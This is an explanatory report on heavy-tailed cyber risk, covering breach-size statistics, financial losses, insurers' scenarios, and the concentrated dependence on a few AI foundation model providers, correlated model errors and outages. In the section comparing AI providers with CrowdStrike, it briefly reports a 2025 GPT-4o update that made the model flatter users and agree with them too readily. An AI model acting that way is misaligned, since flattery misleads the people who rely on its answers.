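Both methods require a threshold, which can affect the result more than the formula does. Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, tried two standard procedures for choosing the threshold in data on accounts that companies had exposed by accident. One kept 2,055 incidents and gave an index of 0.38, while the other kept 27 and gave 0.74.

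If the index is 1 or less, the power law has no finite average, and the average of a real sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows. Actual incidents are limited in size, since nobody can steal more records than exist, but the limit may be far above anything seen so far.

### A larger record without a heavier tail

A power law also makes it possible to calculate how far the record rises when only the number of incidents grows. The chance that all n incidents stay below size x is [1 − (u/x)^a]^n. Setting this to one half gives the median size of the largest incident, which for large n is approximately

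u (n / 0.69)^(1/a)

The median record therefore grows as n to the power 1/a. The median is the right measure because the mean record size, like the mean incident size, is infinite when a is 1 or less.

| Tail index | Share of incidents above any given size that are over ten times that size | Growth of the typical record if there are ten times as many incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 3 times |
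| 1 | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.7 | 20% | 27 times |
| 0.4 | 40% | 316 times |

The Cyentia Institute counted about 450 publicly reported security incidents per quarter in 2008 and about 3,000 in 2024. Eling and colleagues estimated a tail index of about 0.9 for financial losses from malicious incidents. With that index, the increase in Cyentia's count alone would make a typical quarter's largest loss about eight times as large.

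*Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) describes the same effect for running totals. With the paper's index of 0.7 for stolen records, a period twice as long will typically have about 2.7 times as many, because it is more likely to include an enormous theft. The internet can then seem to be getting less secure even when neither the rate nor the sizes of thefts have changed.

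Researchers can avoid this problem by tracking a percentile, such as the loss that only 2.5% of incidents exceed, which does not rise merely because there are more incidents. They can also compare growth in the number of incidents above two size thresholds. If breaches of more than a million records increase faster than breaches of more than 10,000, the tail of the size distribution has become heavier.

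### Stolen records

Maillart and Sornette studied 956 losses of personal data, mainly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. The sizes of losses above about 70,000 records followed a power law with an index of 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of incidents rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of sizes was the same in both periods.

*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) examined 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, drawn from several countries between January 2007 and April 2015. The tail of the size distribution grew heavier over that period, with the tail index falling from 0.57 to 0.37. Under the paper's model for 2015, a breach of more than 50,000 records had a 10% chance of exceeding 10 million. With the 2007 index, the chance would have been under 5%.

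They also estimated that no breach at the time could exceed about 200 million records, and expected this limit to rise by half within five years. But intruders had stolen data on 3 billion Yahoo accounts in 2013, and Yahoo did not disclose the full number until 2017. The estimated limit was too low by a factor of about 15 when the study came out, because the largest breach was still missing from the data.

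Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, instead found no trend in the size or frequency of 2,253 American breaches between 2005 and September 2015, even among the 214 breaches of at least 500,000 records. They also showed how easily a heavy tail can look like a trend. The security company Symantec had reported that the number of exposed records rose 493% from 2012 to 2013, or 282% after a correction to one breach. Edwards and colleagues simulated many years of breaches with a constant underlying risk, and the yearly total still rose by 282% or more in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons.

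The two studies used different data and looked for different kinds of change. Edwards and colleagues let the typical size of a breach vary over time but kept the spread fixed, so their model could easily miss growth in the largest breaches if ordinary ones stayed the same size. They also combined 469 hacks with 312 insider thefts and card frauds.

A forecasting model gave a 25.7% chance of at least one American breach of 80 million records or more in the three years from September 2015. In that time Yahoo disclosed two, of 500 million and more than a billion accounts, and the credit agency Equifax disclosed one that affected about 145 million people. If large breaches occur independently at the forecast rate, the chance of three or more is about 0.4%. Either breaches were getting larger or the model had underestimated the chance of very large ones from the start.

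Wheatley and colleagues' 2019 study of American breaches separated hacks from lost computers, accidental disclosures and insider thefts. The index for hacks fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015, while the sizes of other breaches showed no clear trend. Each estimate used 50 hacks, so the fall is nearly three times the standard error of the difference. The two-threshold comparison also shows a shift toward larger hacks. The number of hacks of more than 10,000 records grew by 8% a year, less than threefold over the period, while the number of more than a million grew by 19% a year, or roughly tenfold. Only 88 hacks exceeded a million records, but the difference in growth is statistically significant.

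The tail of the distribution of records exposed per hack probably became heavier between 2005 and 2017. The tail for financial losses did not necessarily become heavier too, because the cost of a breach rises much more slowly than the number of records.

### Financial losses

Eling and colleagues used three incident databases, starting in 2001 or 2005. The largest, from the data company Advisen, had 111,253 incidents, but the financial loss was known for only 5,789. In that database, losses from malicious incidents grew after 2018. In another, which lists only losses above $100,000, losses from such incidents did not change after 2003. Most of the shifts they detected were significant only under the less strict of two tests, and they concluded that severity had not changed significantly.

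Eling and colleagues changed their conclusion between versions of the paper. In a 2022 draft with the same title, they found that losses were shifting towards smaller sizes. In a later version, they concluded that losses from malicious incidents had become more severe since 2018. Because the three versions differ this much, any change in severity up to about 2020 was probably small compared with the uncertainty in the data.

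The 2023 results also show little growth in the tail itself. The tail index for financial losses from malicious incidents rose slightly, which means the tail became lighter. The clearest change in the other direction was in accidental exposures, where the tail for the number of affected accounts grew heavier after 2016. The draft's introduction reverses these two trends, but the detailed results support the version given here.

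Barbosa and colleagues also used Advisen's data, which covers more than 170,000 incidents at about 90,000 companies. Most direct losses that companies reported were around $0.5 million, but the risk of a single company losing at least $2.5 billion had increased. The economists found that no cyber incident had yet threatened the financial system as a whole.

The Cyentia Institute's 2025 study used the same database, now owned by Zywave, so its results are not independent of the other two. Between 2008 and 2024, the median reported loss rose 15-fold, from $190,000 to almost $3 million, and extreme losses rose fivefold to $32 million. Inflation explains little of this, since consumer prices rose by less than half. Because the median grew faster, extreme losses went from about 34 times the median to about 11 times. The median may have risen partly because companies with small losses became less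 likely to disclose them.

Insurance claims include many incidents that never become public. Verizon compared American claims for incidents in 2019 with those for incidents in 2024. Consumer prices rose about 23% between those years.

| | 2019 | 2024 | Increase after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $60,000 | $110,000 | Almost 50% |
| Loss that 10% of claims exceeded | $435,000 | $1.05 million | 96% |
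| Loss that 2.5% of claims exceeded | $2.44 million | $5.14 million | 71% |

These percentiles also give a rough tail index. Between the top 10% and the top 2.5%, the share of claims falls by a factor of four, so

a = ln 4 / ln(top 2.5% loss / top 10% loss)

This gives 0.80 for 2019 and 0.87 for 2024. Large losses became much larger in those five years, but so did ordinary ones, and the tail did not become heavier. The comparison could still change, because claims from 2024 may grow as lawsuits finish, and policy limits hide part of the largest losses. A change in the mix of insured companies could also affect the comparison.

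### Whether incidents became more frequent

The number of the worst incidents changed in most of the data, which makes any increase in their size harder to interpret.

| Study | Period | Change in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 2000 to 2008 | Steep rise until July 2006, then level |
| Wheatley and colleagues, 2016 | 2007 to 2015 | Large breaches level in the United States, rising elsewhere |
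| Edwards and colleagues | 2005 to 2015 | Level |
| Wheatley and colleagues, 2019 | 2005 to 2017 | Large breaches level overall, hacks rising |
| Eling and colleagues | About two decades to 2021 | Exponential growth in malicious incidents |
| Cyentia Institute | 2008 to 2024 | More than sixfold rise, level in the mid-2010s, steep again from about 2019 |
| Barbosa and colleagues | 2004 to 2023 | Attacks almost doubled compared with before the pandemic |

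These findings conflict less than they appear to. Large American data breaches happened at a fairly steady rate from about 2006 until the late 2010s, and the studies that found no growth mostly cover that period. The sharpest increases came later, with the spread of ransomware, or in types of incident that those studies left out.

Better reporting explains some of the increase, as Barbosa and colleagues acknowledge. Late reporting has the opposite effect, because some recent incidents are not yet in the data. In Advisen's data, an incident entered the database an average of 836 days after someone first noticed it. Eling and colleagues estimated how many recent incidents were still missing, and with this correction, growth was much faster than in the raw counts.

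American state laws require companies to file notices of data breaches, so researchers can study breaches without relying on press reports. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research by Australian actuaries who used thousands of these notices. Corrected for late reports, the notices show a fairly stable frequency of breaches before 2020 and an increase afterwards.

The Cyentia Institute estimates that an average company's chance of having at least one significant incident in a year rose from 2.5% in 2008 to 9.3% in 2024. But the chance fell for companies with revenues above $100 billion, which can suffer the largest losses.

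The rise in the number of incidents could therefore explain a large increase in the worst losses. On its own, it would be expected to raise the largest quarterly loss eightfold between 2008 and 2024, but the most expensive incidents of 2017 and 2024 cost at most about three times as much as Code Red did in 2001. The comparison is rough because the eightfold figure is for losses at single companies, while each of these incidents hit many. Still, it gives no sign that the largest losses have grown faster than the number of incidents would suggest. The main exception is the number of records stolen in hacks, whose distribution also became heavier-tailed.

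### Larger companies, more data or shared software

The number of records stolen per breach can have a heavy-tailed distribution even if no two companies share any software. Maillart and Sornette showed how the sizes of organisations could produce this tail. The number of organisations with at least S employees falls roughly as 1/S (Zipf's law), and in their data the largest losses grew as S^1.3. An organisation therefore needs a workforce at least proportional to V^(1/1.3) to lose V records, and the number of organisations that large falls as V^(−0.77). If an intruder who gets in is about as likely to take many records as few, the tail index should be about 0.77, close to the 0.7 they measured.

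Wheatley and colleagues found in 2016 that the frequency and size of breaches each grew as roughly the 0.6th power of a company's market value. A company worth ten times as much had about four times as many breaches, and they were about four times as large. In the 2019 data, large web companies had about 4% of breaches but 79% of the exposed records that the researchers could assign to an industry. The largest possible theft grew as such companies collected more data, which is probably the main reason the tail for hacked records became heavier.

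Company size does less to explain the rise in financial losses. According to the Cyentia Institute, losses rose eightfold as a share of the victim's revenue, and companies with revenues under $100 million made up a growing share of victims.

The breach studies measured the size of organisations but not the software they shared, so they could not separate the effects of the two. Most databases make this harder because they usually record a separate incident for each organisation affected. The MOVEit thefts may therefore appear as 2,700 incidents of ordinary size instead of one very large one.

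Shared software would show up as clustering, with many incidents in some months and few in others. For independent incidents, the variance of the number in each period should be about equal to the mean. In the 2019 study by Wheatley and colleagues, the variance of the half-yearly number of hacks rose from 2 to 3.5 times the mean. Shared flaws could make the variance exceed the mean, but so could changes in criminal activity or a database that adds reports in batches. The rise in the ratio is not evidence that clustering got worse, because the study's model produces such a rise automatically when the average number of hacks grows.

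Insurance claims provide the most direct evidence about shared suppliers. Verizon found a median loss of about $253,000 for claims involving the software supply chain, three times the median for all claims. The top 2.5% of supply-chain losses were at least 400 times the median, compared with about 60 times for claims in general. This suggests failures of shared software have a heavier tail than other incidents, even when each victim's loss is counted separately. But only 600 such claims had a recorded loss, so the top 2.5% is about 15 claims, and several may come from the same incident. Verizon does not report whether this tail grew over time.

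A better test would add up each fault's losses across all the organisations it harmed, then compare the totals with the number of customers each supplier had at the time. If shared dependence explains the growth, the totals should rise with the number of customers, even after allowing for each customer's size.

### Insurers' scenarios and actual losses

Insurers worry most about incidents much larger than any in these databases. In 2015 Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, published a scenario in which attackers damage power stations and black out 15 American states. It put the cost to the US economy at $243 billion, or more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version. In 2017 it estimated an average loss of $53 billion for an extreme failure of a cloud provider, with a range of about $15 billion to $121 billion. In a 2023 scenario, it estimated that an attack on the world's payment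 systems would cost $3.5 trillion over five years.

Actual losses have been far smaller. The highest estimate for the CrowdStrike failure, $15 billion, is less than 1% of the loss in the payments scenario. The Amazon outage of October 2025 cost American companies about a hundredth of the average loss in Lloyd's extreme cloud failure scenario, although it was much shorter than the outages insurers fear most.

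This record does not show that the scenarios are unrealistic. By the highest estimates, two incidents between 2015 and 2024 each cost about $12 billion or more in 2023 prices. The blackout scenario would cost about $310 billion in the same prices, or 26 times as much. If the power law continues that far with an index of 0.9, about 5% of incidents above $12 billion would exceed $310 billion, so one would occur roughly every 90 years. The interval would be about 50 years with an index of 0.7 and 200 years with an index of 1.15. Even if one occurred every 50 years on average, a given decade would have about an 80% chance of having none.

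The calculation is only illustrative. It takes an index that researchers estimated mostly from losses at single companies and applies it to incidents that hit many, and it assumes that two incidents in a decade are typical. It also ignores what would limit the damage, such as how many organisations use the failed service, how long repairs take and whether customers have an alternative. A new supplier with far more customers could make the estimate obsolete.

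Insurers also cannot learn the full cost of such an incident from their own payments. Eling and colleagues cite a 2022 study by the research institute of the reinsurer Swiss Re, which found that insurance covers less than 10% of cyber losses. Parametrix expected insurance to cover a similarly small share of the losses from the CrowdStrike failure.

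## Shared dependence on a few foundation models

Foundation models are large AI models that software companies build into many different products. The companies that sell access to these models could end up with more customers than any supplier in the record so far. A business can depend on a model without having chosen it, because the model is part of other software the business uses, the way many businesses depended on Log4j.

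Past software failures suggest three dangers. A provider's service can stop for all its customers at once, models from different providers can make the same mistakes, and faults can pass between AI agents that work together.

### How concentrated use is

In October 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT received 62.9% of American visits to seven leading chatbots, Google's Gemini 16.5% and Anthropic's Claude 14.8%, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026). ChatGPT has a larger lead in referrals from chatbots to other websites. Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026) puts its worldwide share of those referrals at 76.85% in April 2026, down from 84.21% a year earlier.

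Neither figure covers the models that companies build into their own systems, and two investment firms' estimates of that market conflict. Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 executives of large companies and found that OpenAI received about 56% of their spending on models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. In December 2025, Menlo Ventures put Anthropic first, with 40% of the business market against 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google, according to Appalach AI's *Anthropic Hits 40% of Enterprise AI Spend*. Each firm has invested in the company it put first.

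The two firms agree much more closely on the three companies' combined share. Menlo put it at 88%, and the executives in the other survey expected 89% in 2026. No single provider has a share close to the 94% that Windows had when Geer and colleagues wrote their report, and whether any provider exceeds the report's proposed 50% limit depends on the measure.

### Outages at AI providers

AI services fail often by the standards of business software. Uptime Institute (2026) reports that Anthropic's programming interface, through which other companies' products use Claude, was available 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, which means about 20 hours of disruption. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reports about 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for the Claude website over the 90 days to early September.

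Ookla, which runs the outage-reporting site Downdetector, analysed 471 days of American users' reports up to April 2026. It counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its median daily reports. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had 6 such days between them in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

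Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, and much of the rise probably reflects its growing popularity. Hardly anyone reported problems with Claude in early 2025, so its median stayed low. Once it had many more users, a fairly ordinary fault could exceed the threshold. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in that quarter, but it had the most reports in one day of any service in the data, about 68,000 on 2 December 2025. The totals count each service's days separately, so they do not show how often several services failed together.

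Three of them did on 3 September 2026. The table gives times in UTC.

| Service | Problems began | Problems ended | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 13:23 | 16:16 | An "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:00 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT | About 14:43 | First fix at 15:17, then more errors until at least 16:15 | A routing error |

Grok belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that after the outage the company also apologised to other businesses that use its Memphis computers, without naming them. ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* reports that Anthropic rents all the capacity of one SpaceX data centre, Colossus 1. A failure in Memphis could therefore have affected both Grok and Claude,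 but Anthropic did not say whether its own outage was connected.

ChatGPT's errors began more than an hour later. Some people suggested that users who could not reach Claude or Grok had overloaded ChatGPT, but OpenAI mentioned only the routing error. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no evidence of a shared cloud or network failure, and the large cloud companies reported no outages. Some people also had trouble with Gemini, but Google did not report an incident. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) also found no confirmation of a common cause.

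Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that all three services rarely fail at once. Based on Notebookcheck's figures, ChatGPT and Claude would both be down at the same time for roughly 11 minutes a year if they failed independently. On 3 September, their outages overlapped for at least half an hour. This is only weak evidence of a common cause, because failures are probably more likely at busy times of day, when every service is under strain, and people would have found an overlap between any few large services just as striking.

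### When every firm buys the same algorithm

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms can each have a good reason to choose the same algorithm and still end up worse off. In their model, two firms take turns hiring from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter. The recruiters make separate mistakes, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, including its mistakes.

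Suppose only one of three candidates is excellent. A recruiter has a 60% chance of ranking that candidate first and otherwise ranks them last, while the algorithm has an 80% chance of ranking them first. A coin toss decides which firm hires first. The table shows a firm's chance of hiring the excellent candidate.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 42% | 36% |
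| This firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms use it, and each has a 40% chance of hiring the excellent candidate. Each would have had a 42% chance if both had kept their recruiters, because a second recruiter might notice the candidate after the first had made a mistake, while a second copy of the algorithm would repeat the mistake. Neither firm hires the candidate 20% of the time when both use the algorithm, compared with 16% when both use recruiters.

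An accurate enough algorithm removes the problem. In this example, both firms gain from sharing the algorithm if it is right more than 84% of the time. If it is right less than 75% of the time, a firm whose competitor uses it does better by keeping its own recruiter.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure in 2022 for the people whom every system rejects:

(share of people whom all systems wrongly reject) / (share expected if the systems made independent errors)

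Bommasani and colleagues tested whether systems that share components, such as training data or a foundation model, fail the same people more often. They divided the rate at which all the systems fail the same person by the rate expected if their errors were independent. For example, if three employers each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants, independent errors would lead to 0.8% being rejected by all three. If 4% are rejected by all three, the measure is 5. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) describes the results as support for the hypothesis that sharing components makes such failures more common.

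Cohen and colleagues also explain why training several models on the same data may not help. Suppose a group of good applicants makes up one in 1,000 of the population. A random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from that group, in which case every model trained on the sample may reject the whole group, even if the models differ in other ways. With a sample of 5,000, the chance falls to 0.7%. Retraining a model on the same data can correct mistakes caused by random choices during training, but not those caused by missing data.

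### Whether different models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often large language models (LLMs) choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking among the wrong options at random would have produced a match 33% of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

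Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, were similar in size or shared the same underlying design. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even if they came from different companies. In the first set, the researchers' statistical model implies that two models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would choose the same wrong answer about 74% of the time. Because more accurate models make fewer mistakes, identical mistakes could become rarer overall while making up a larger share of all mistakes.

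One pair of models, from Google and a smaller company called Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting the two models. A buyer who chose both for variety would have gained almost none, and could not have known this from the companies' names.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as the probability it gave minus the outcome, which was 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

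Such a high correlation would leave little benefit in asking several models. If n forecasters have errors of the same typical size, with correlation r between any two, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

[1 + (n − 1) r] / n

If three forecasters have equal error variance and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.77, averaging their forecasts reduces that variance by only 15%. The reduction would be 53% at a correlation of 0.2, and 67% if the errors were independent.

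The correlation of 0.77 does not prove that the models share a bias, because some of it must have arisen from the uncertainty of the outcomes themselves. Two people who each give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads make the same error on every toss, so their errors have a correlation of 1 although both forecasts are perfect. All three models also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias. The site's human forecasters did considerably better, so the models' errors were not just bad luck.

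Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had begun to copy the models. On 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people's forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted. But they also moved towards the correct answer, and once Spiro allowed for that, no significant effect remained. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus attracts experienced forecasters who may be less likely than most people to rely on a chatbot.

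### How much agreement to expect

Any claim that models agree too often requires a baseline for how often they would agree if they were independent. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, showed that the choice of baseline can determine the result. Two of them were questioning research they had worked on, since Garg was one of Kim's co-authors and Raghavan had developed the 2021 hiring model with Kleinberg.

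Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions. But if half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and each model independently has a 60% chance of answering each of the others correctly, the figure rises to 76%. It rises because some questions are harder than others, as some inputs are in Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs.

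Jo and colleagues applied a method that psychologists use to score exams. It gives model j a probability of answering item i correctly of

Φ(aᵢ θⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for that item, and Φ is a standard function that turns the result into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so the method also allows for wrong answers that are especially tempting. Any agreement left over counts as excess correlation.

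When the researchers treated all items as equally easy, the data that Kim and colleagues had used still showed strong excess correlation. Letting easiness vary between items removed most of the excess, and some pairs of models then agreed slightly less than expected.

That is not conclusive, because the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. If all the models share a weakness, the questions it affects will look hard. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing only OpenAI's models, which very probably have much in common. The method found almost no excess correlation among them until the researchers added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement. They could not tell from these experiments whether the full set of models was independent or too similar for the method to work.

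Why two models make the same mistake matters less to someone who uses one to check the other. If both give the same wrong drug dose, the patient gets that dose whether the question was hard or the models had learned from the same bad data. The cause does matter for the remedy, because a model trained on different data could correct errors caused by gaps in the first model's data but may do no better on a question that is hard for every model.

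### Whether a shared model excludes more people

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If every firm used the same model for the same type of job, 75% of applicants would get no interview anywhere, however many firms there were. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would get none. When each of the 20 firms used a randomly chosen LLM, about 20% got none. Using different models therefore greatly reduced the share of applicants without an interview, even though the models' errors were correlated. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, since good recruiters would also agree to reject an unsuitable applicant.

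*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) questions whether such exclusion is an argument against a shared algorithm. It considers who ends up with a job rather than who gets an interview. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people are left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Under a shared ranking, the first firm hires the top candidate and the runner-up becomes the next firm's first choice, so a candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another.

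A shared algorithm might still exclude a particular group, such as people of one race. Hedden and Raghavan argue that this risk depends on the available algorithms. If each one ranks some group at the very bottom, sharing one guarantees that a whole group gets no jobs, while with a mixture every group might get some. If none is that biased, sharing one will not exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the hiring results follow directly from one ranking.

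They think a stronger objection is that a shared algorithm wastes information, because different algorithms can correct one another's mistakes and give unfamiliar types of candidates a chance. But they do not consider this decisive against monoculture either, because one company could combine many algorithms into a single ranking that does at least as well as the separate ones, although they are unsure whether this is feasible in practice.

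Their argument about exclusion depends on the number of jobs being fixed, so that one candidate's loss is another's gain. Many errors have no offsetting gain. If every hospital's model misses the same type of tumour, no other patient benefits, and if every company's model misses the same security flaw, all of them are open to attack. These cases resemble the software failures in the record more than hiring does.

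### Faults passing between agents

AI agents often work in groups where one agent's output becomes another's input, so one agent's mistake can reach the others. For example, if one agent copies a price wrongly into a summary, every agent that relies on the summary will use the wrong price.

Such faults spread through interconnection, as the Morris worm did when it followed lists of trusted machines. Agents read one another's work by design, so there is no flaw to patch. They can also exchange thousands of messages before a person reads any, which makes a group of agents tightly coupled in Perrow's sense.

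### When one model writes and tests the same code

Companies increasingly use AI to write software, review it and look for ways to attack it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that these checks lose much of their value if the same model, or closely related ones, do all three jobs. For a given task x, let b(x) be the chance that the model writing the code introduces a flaw, and t(x) the chance that the model testing it misses that flaw. The overall chance that a flaw gets through is

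E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

This has the same form as Littlewood and Miller's formula for two programs. The covariance is positive if the tester tends to miss flaws on the same tasks where the writer tends to introduce them. Ghanem expects the covariance to be larger for related models, because a pattern the writer has learned to treat as normal will also look normal to the tester.

Ghanem proposes measuring this by dividing the tester's miss rate on the writer's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws from elsewhere. Suppose the writer introduces a flaw in 5% of tasks and the tester misses 10% of flaws planted by other people. If the ratio is 1, flaws get through in 0.5% of tasks. If the tester misses 60% of the writer's own flaws, the ratio is 6 and flaws get through in 3% of tasks. A company that had checked its tester only on planted flaws would expect 0.5%.

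In the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, automated systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws. This result is weak evidence about the ratio, because the systems had not written the flawed code.

Ghanem hypothesizes that writing, defending and testing fail together. Nobody has yet measured whether they do, but there is evidence for parts of the hypothesis. Ghanem cites a study of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and every model made much the same errors. In the two experiments described earlier, programs that coding agents wrote separately also failed together. In the study by Kim and colleagues, models that graded other models' answers gave too much credit to weaker models, because a grader accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Inputs that defeat one model often defeat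 others as well.

Buying the tester from another company may not solve the problem, since both companies probably trained their models on much of the same public code. Ghanem expects more from tools that do not learn from examples, such as programs that check code against fixed rules or prove mathematically that it meets its specification. Those tools cover only certain types of flaw and cannot detect a mistake in the specification itself. A human reviewer can, but the review is independent only if the reviewer has not already read the model's verdict.

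### AI providers compared with CrowdStrike

AI providers, like CrowdStrike, can change their product for everyone at once. The models run on the provider's computers, so customers have nothing to install and usually cannot test a change before it takes effect.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, in a way that made it flatter people and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's tests had given good results, and the small group of users who tried the new version first had seemed to like it. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it. A staged release would have stopped CrowdStrike's faulty file, because a crashed computer is easy to recognise, but it works less well for a fault that looks like an improvement.

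Providers usually let developers who build products on a model keep using a particular version for some time after a newer one appears, so they can test the new version before switching and go back if it causes trouble. This does not protect them from faults in the systems that run the models, just as CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the sensor but not the pattern files. An older version would have been little help on the morning of 23 November 2026, when errors affected at least five current Claude models and others at the same time, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026).

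Customers can also change providers more easily than they could replace Windows or a security program, because many models accept the same plain-language instructions. eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that 81% of the technology executives in Andreessen Horowitz's survey were using or testing at least three families of models, up from 68% a year before. Andreessen Horowitz's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* describes a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, of which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least roughly 40% must have used both.

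A company with two providers may still be unable to switch between them within minutes. It may use one for customer service and the other for programming, with instructions and tests written for each. Permanent changes of provider are also uncommon. BigDATAwire reported in 2025 that only 11% of teams in a Menlo survey had changed providers in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same company.

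Switching also becomes harder if everyone does it at once. If ChatGPT failed and all its American visitors went to Gemini and Claude, those two services would receive about three times their usual number of visits. If Claude failed and its visitors spread across the other services in proportion to their size, each would receive about 17% more visits. The largest provider's customers therefore have the least reliable alternatives. Extra traffic of this kind made Microsoft's email outage worse. Ticong (2026) adds in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that a second provider helps little when several fail together, as they did in September.

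The clearest difference from the CrowdStrike incident is that an AI provider's engineers can fix a fault on their own machines, as Amazon's and Cloudflare's engineers did, without anyone having to visit millions of computers. On 23 November Anthropic announced a fix 18 minutes after it began investigating, and the service looked normal again an hour later.

### The scale of AI incidents so far

No known failure of an AI model or service has caused losses close to those from NotPetya or the CrowdStrike outage. The September outages lasted about three hours, and most people could do other work during them. Parametrix estimated that the CrowdStrike outage in July 2024 cost the Fortune 500 $5.4 billion. At $50 an hour, 36 million people would have had to stop all work for three hours to lose that much.

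An outage of the same length could do more harm as companies give AI agents longer tasks and more responsibility. Someone who loses access to a chatbot for three hours can still write an email without it, but a company that has replaced its customer service staff with agents may have nobody left who can do the work, and its backup AI provider may be overloaded.

Losses from shared errors are much harder to find than losses from outages. If several banks' models misjudge the same type of borrower, each bank will record ordinary bad loans, and no database will list them as one incident. The low known total is therefore better evidence about outages than about shared errors.

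Shared mistakes in code could also be harder to repair than a flaw in a shared library, which needs only one corrected version. If models have written the same mistake into thousands of companies' own programs, correcting the models will not fix that code. Each company would have to find and repair its own copy, and nobody would have a list of the companies to warn.
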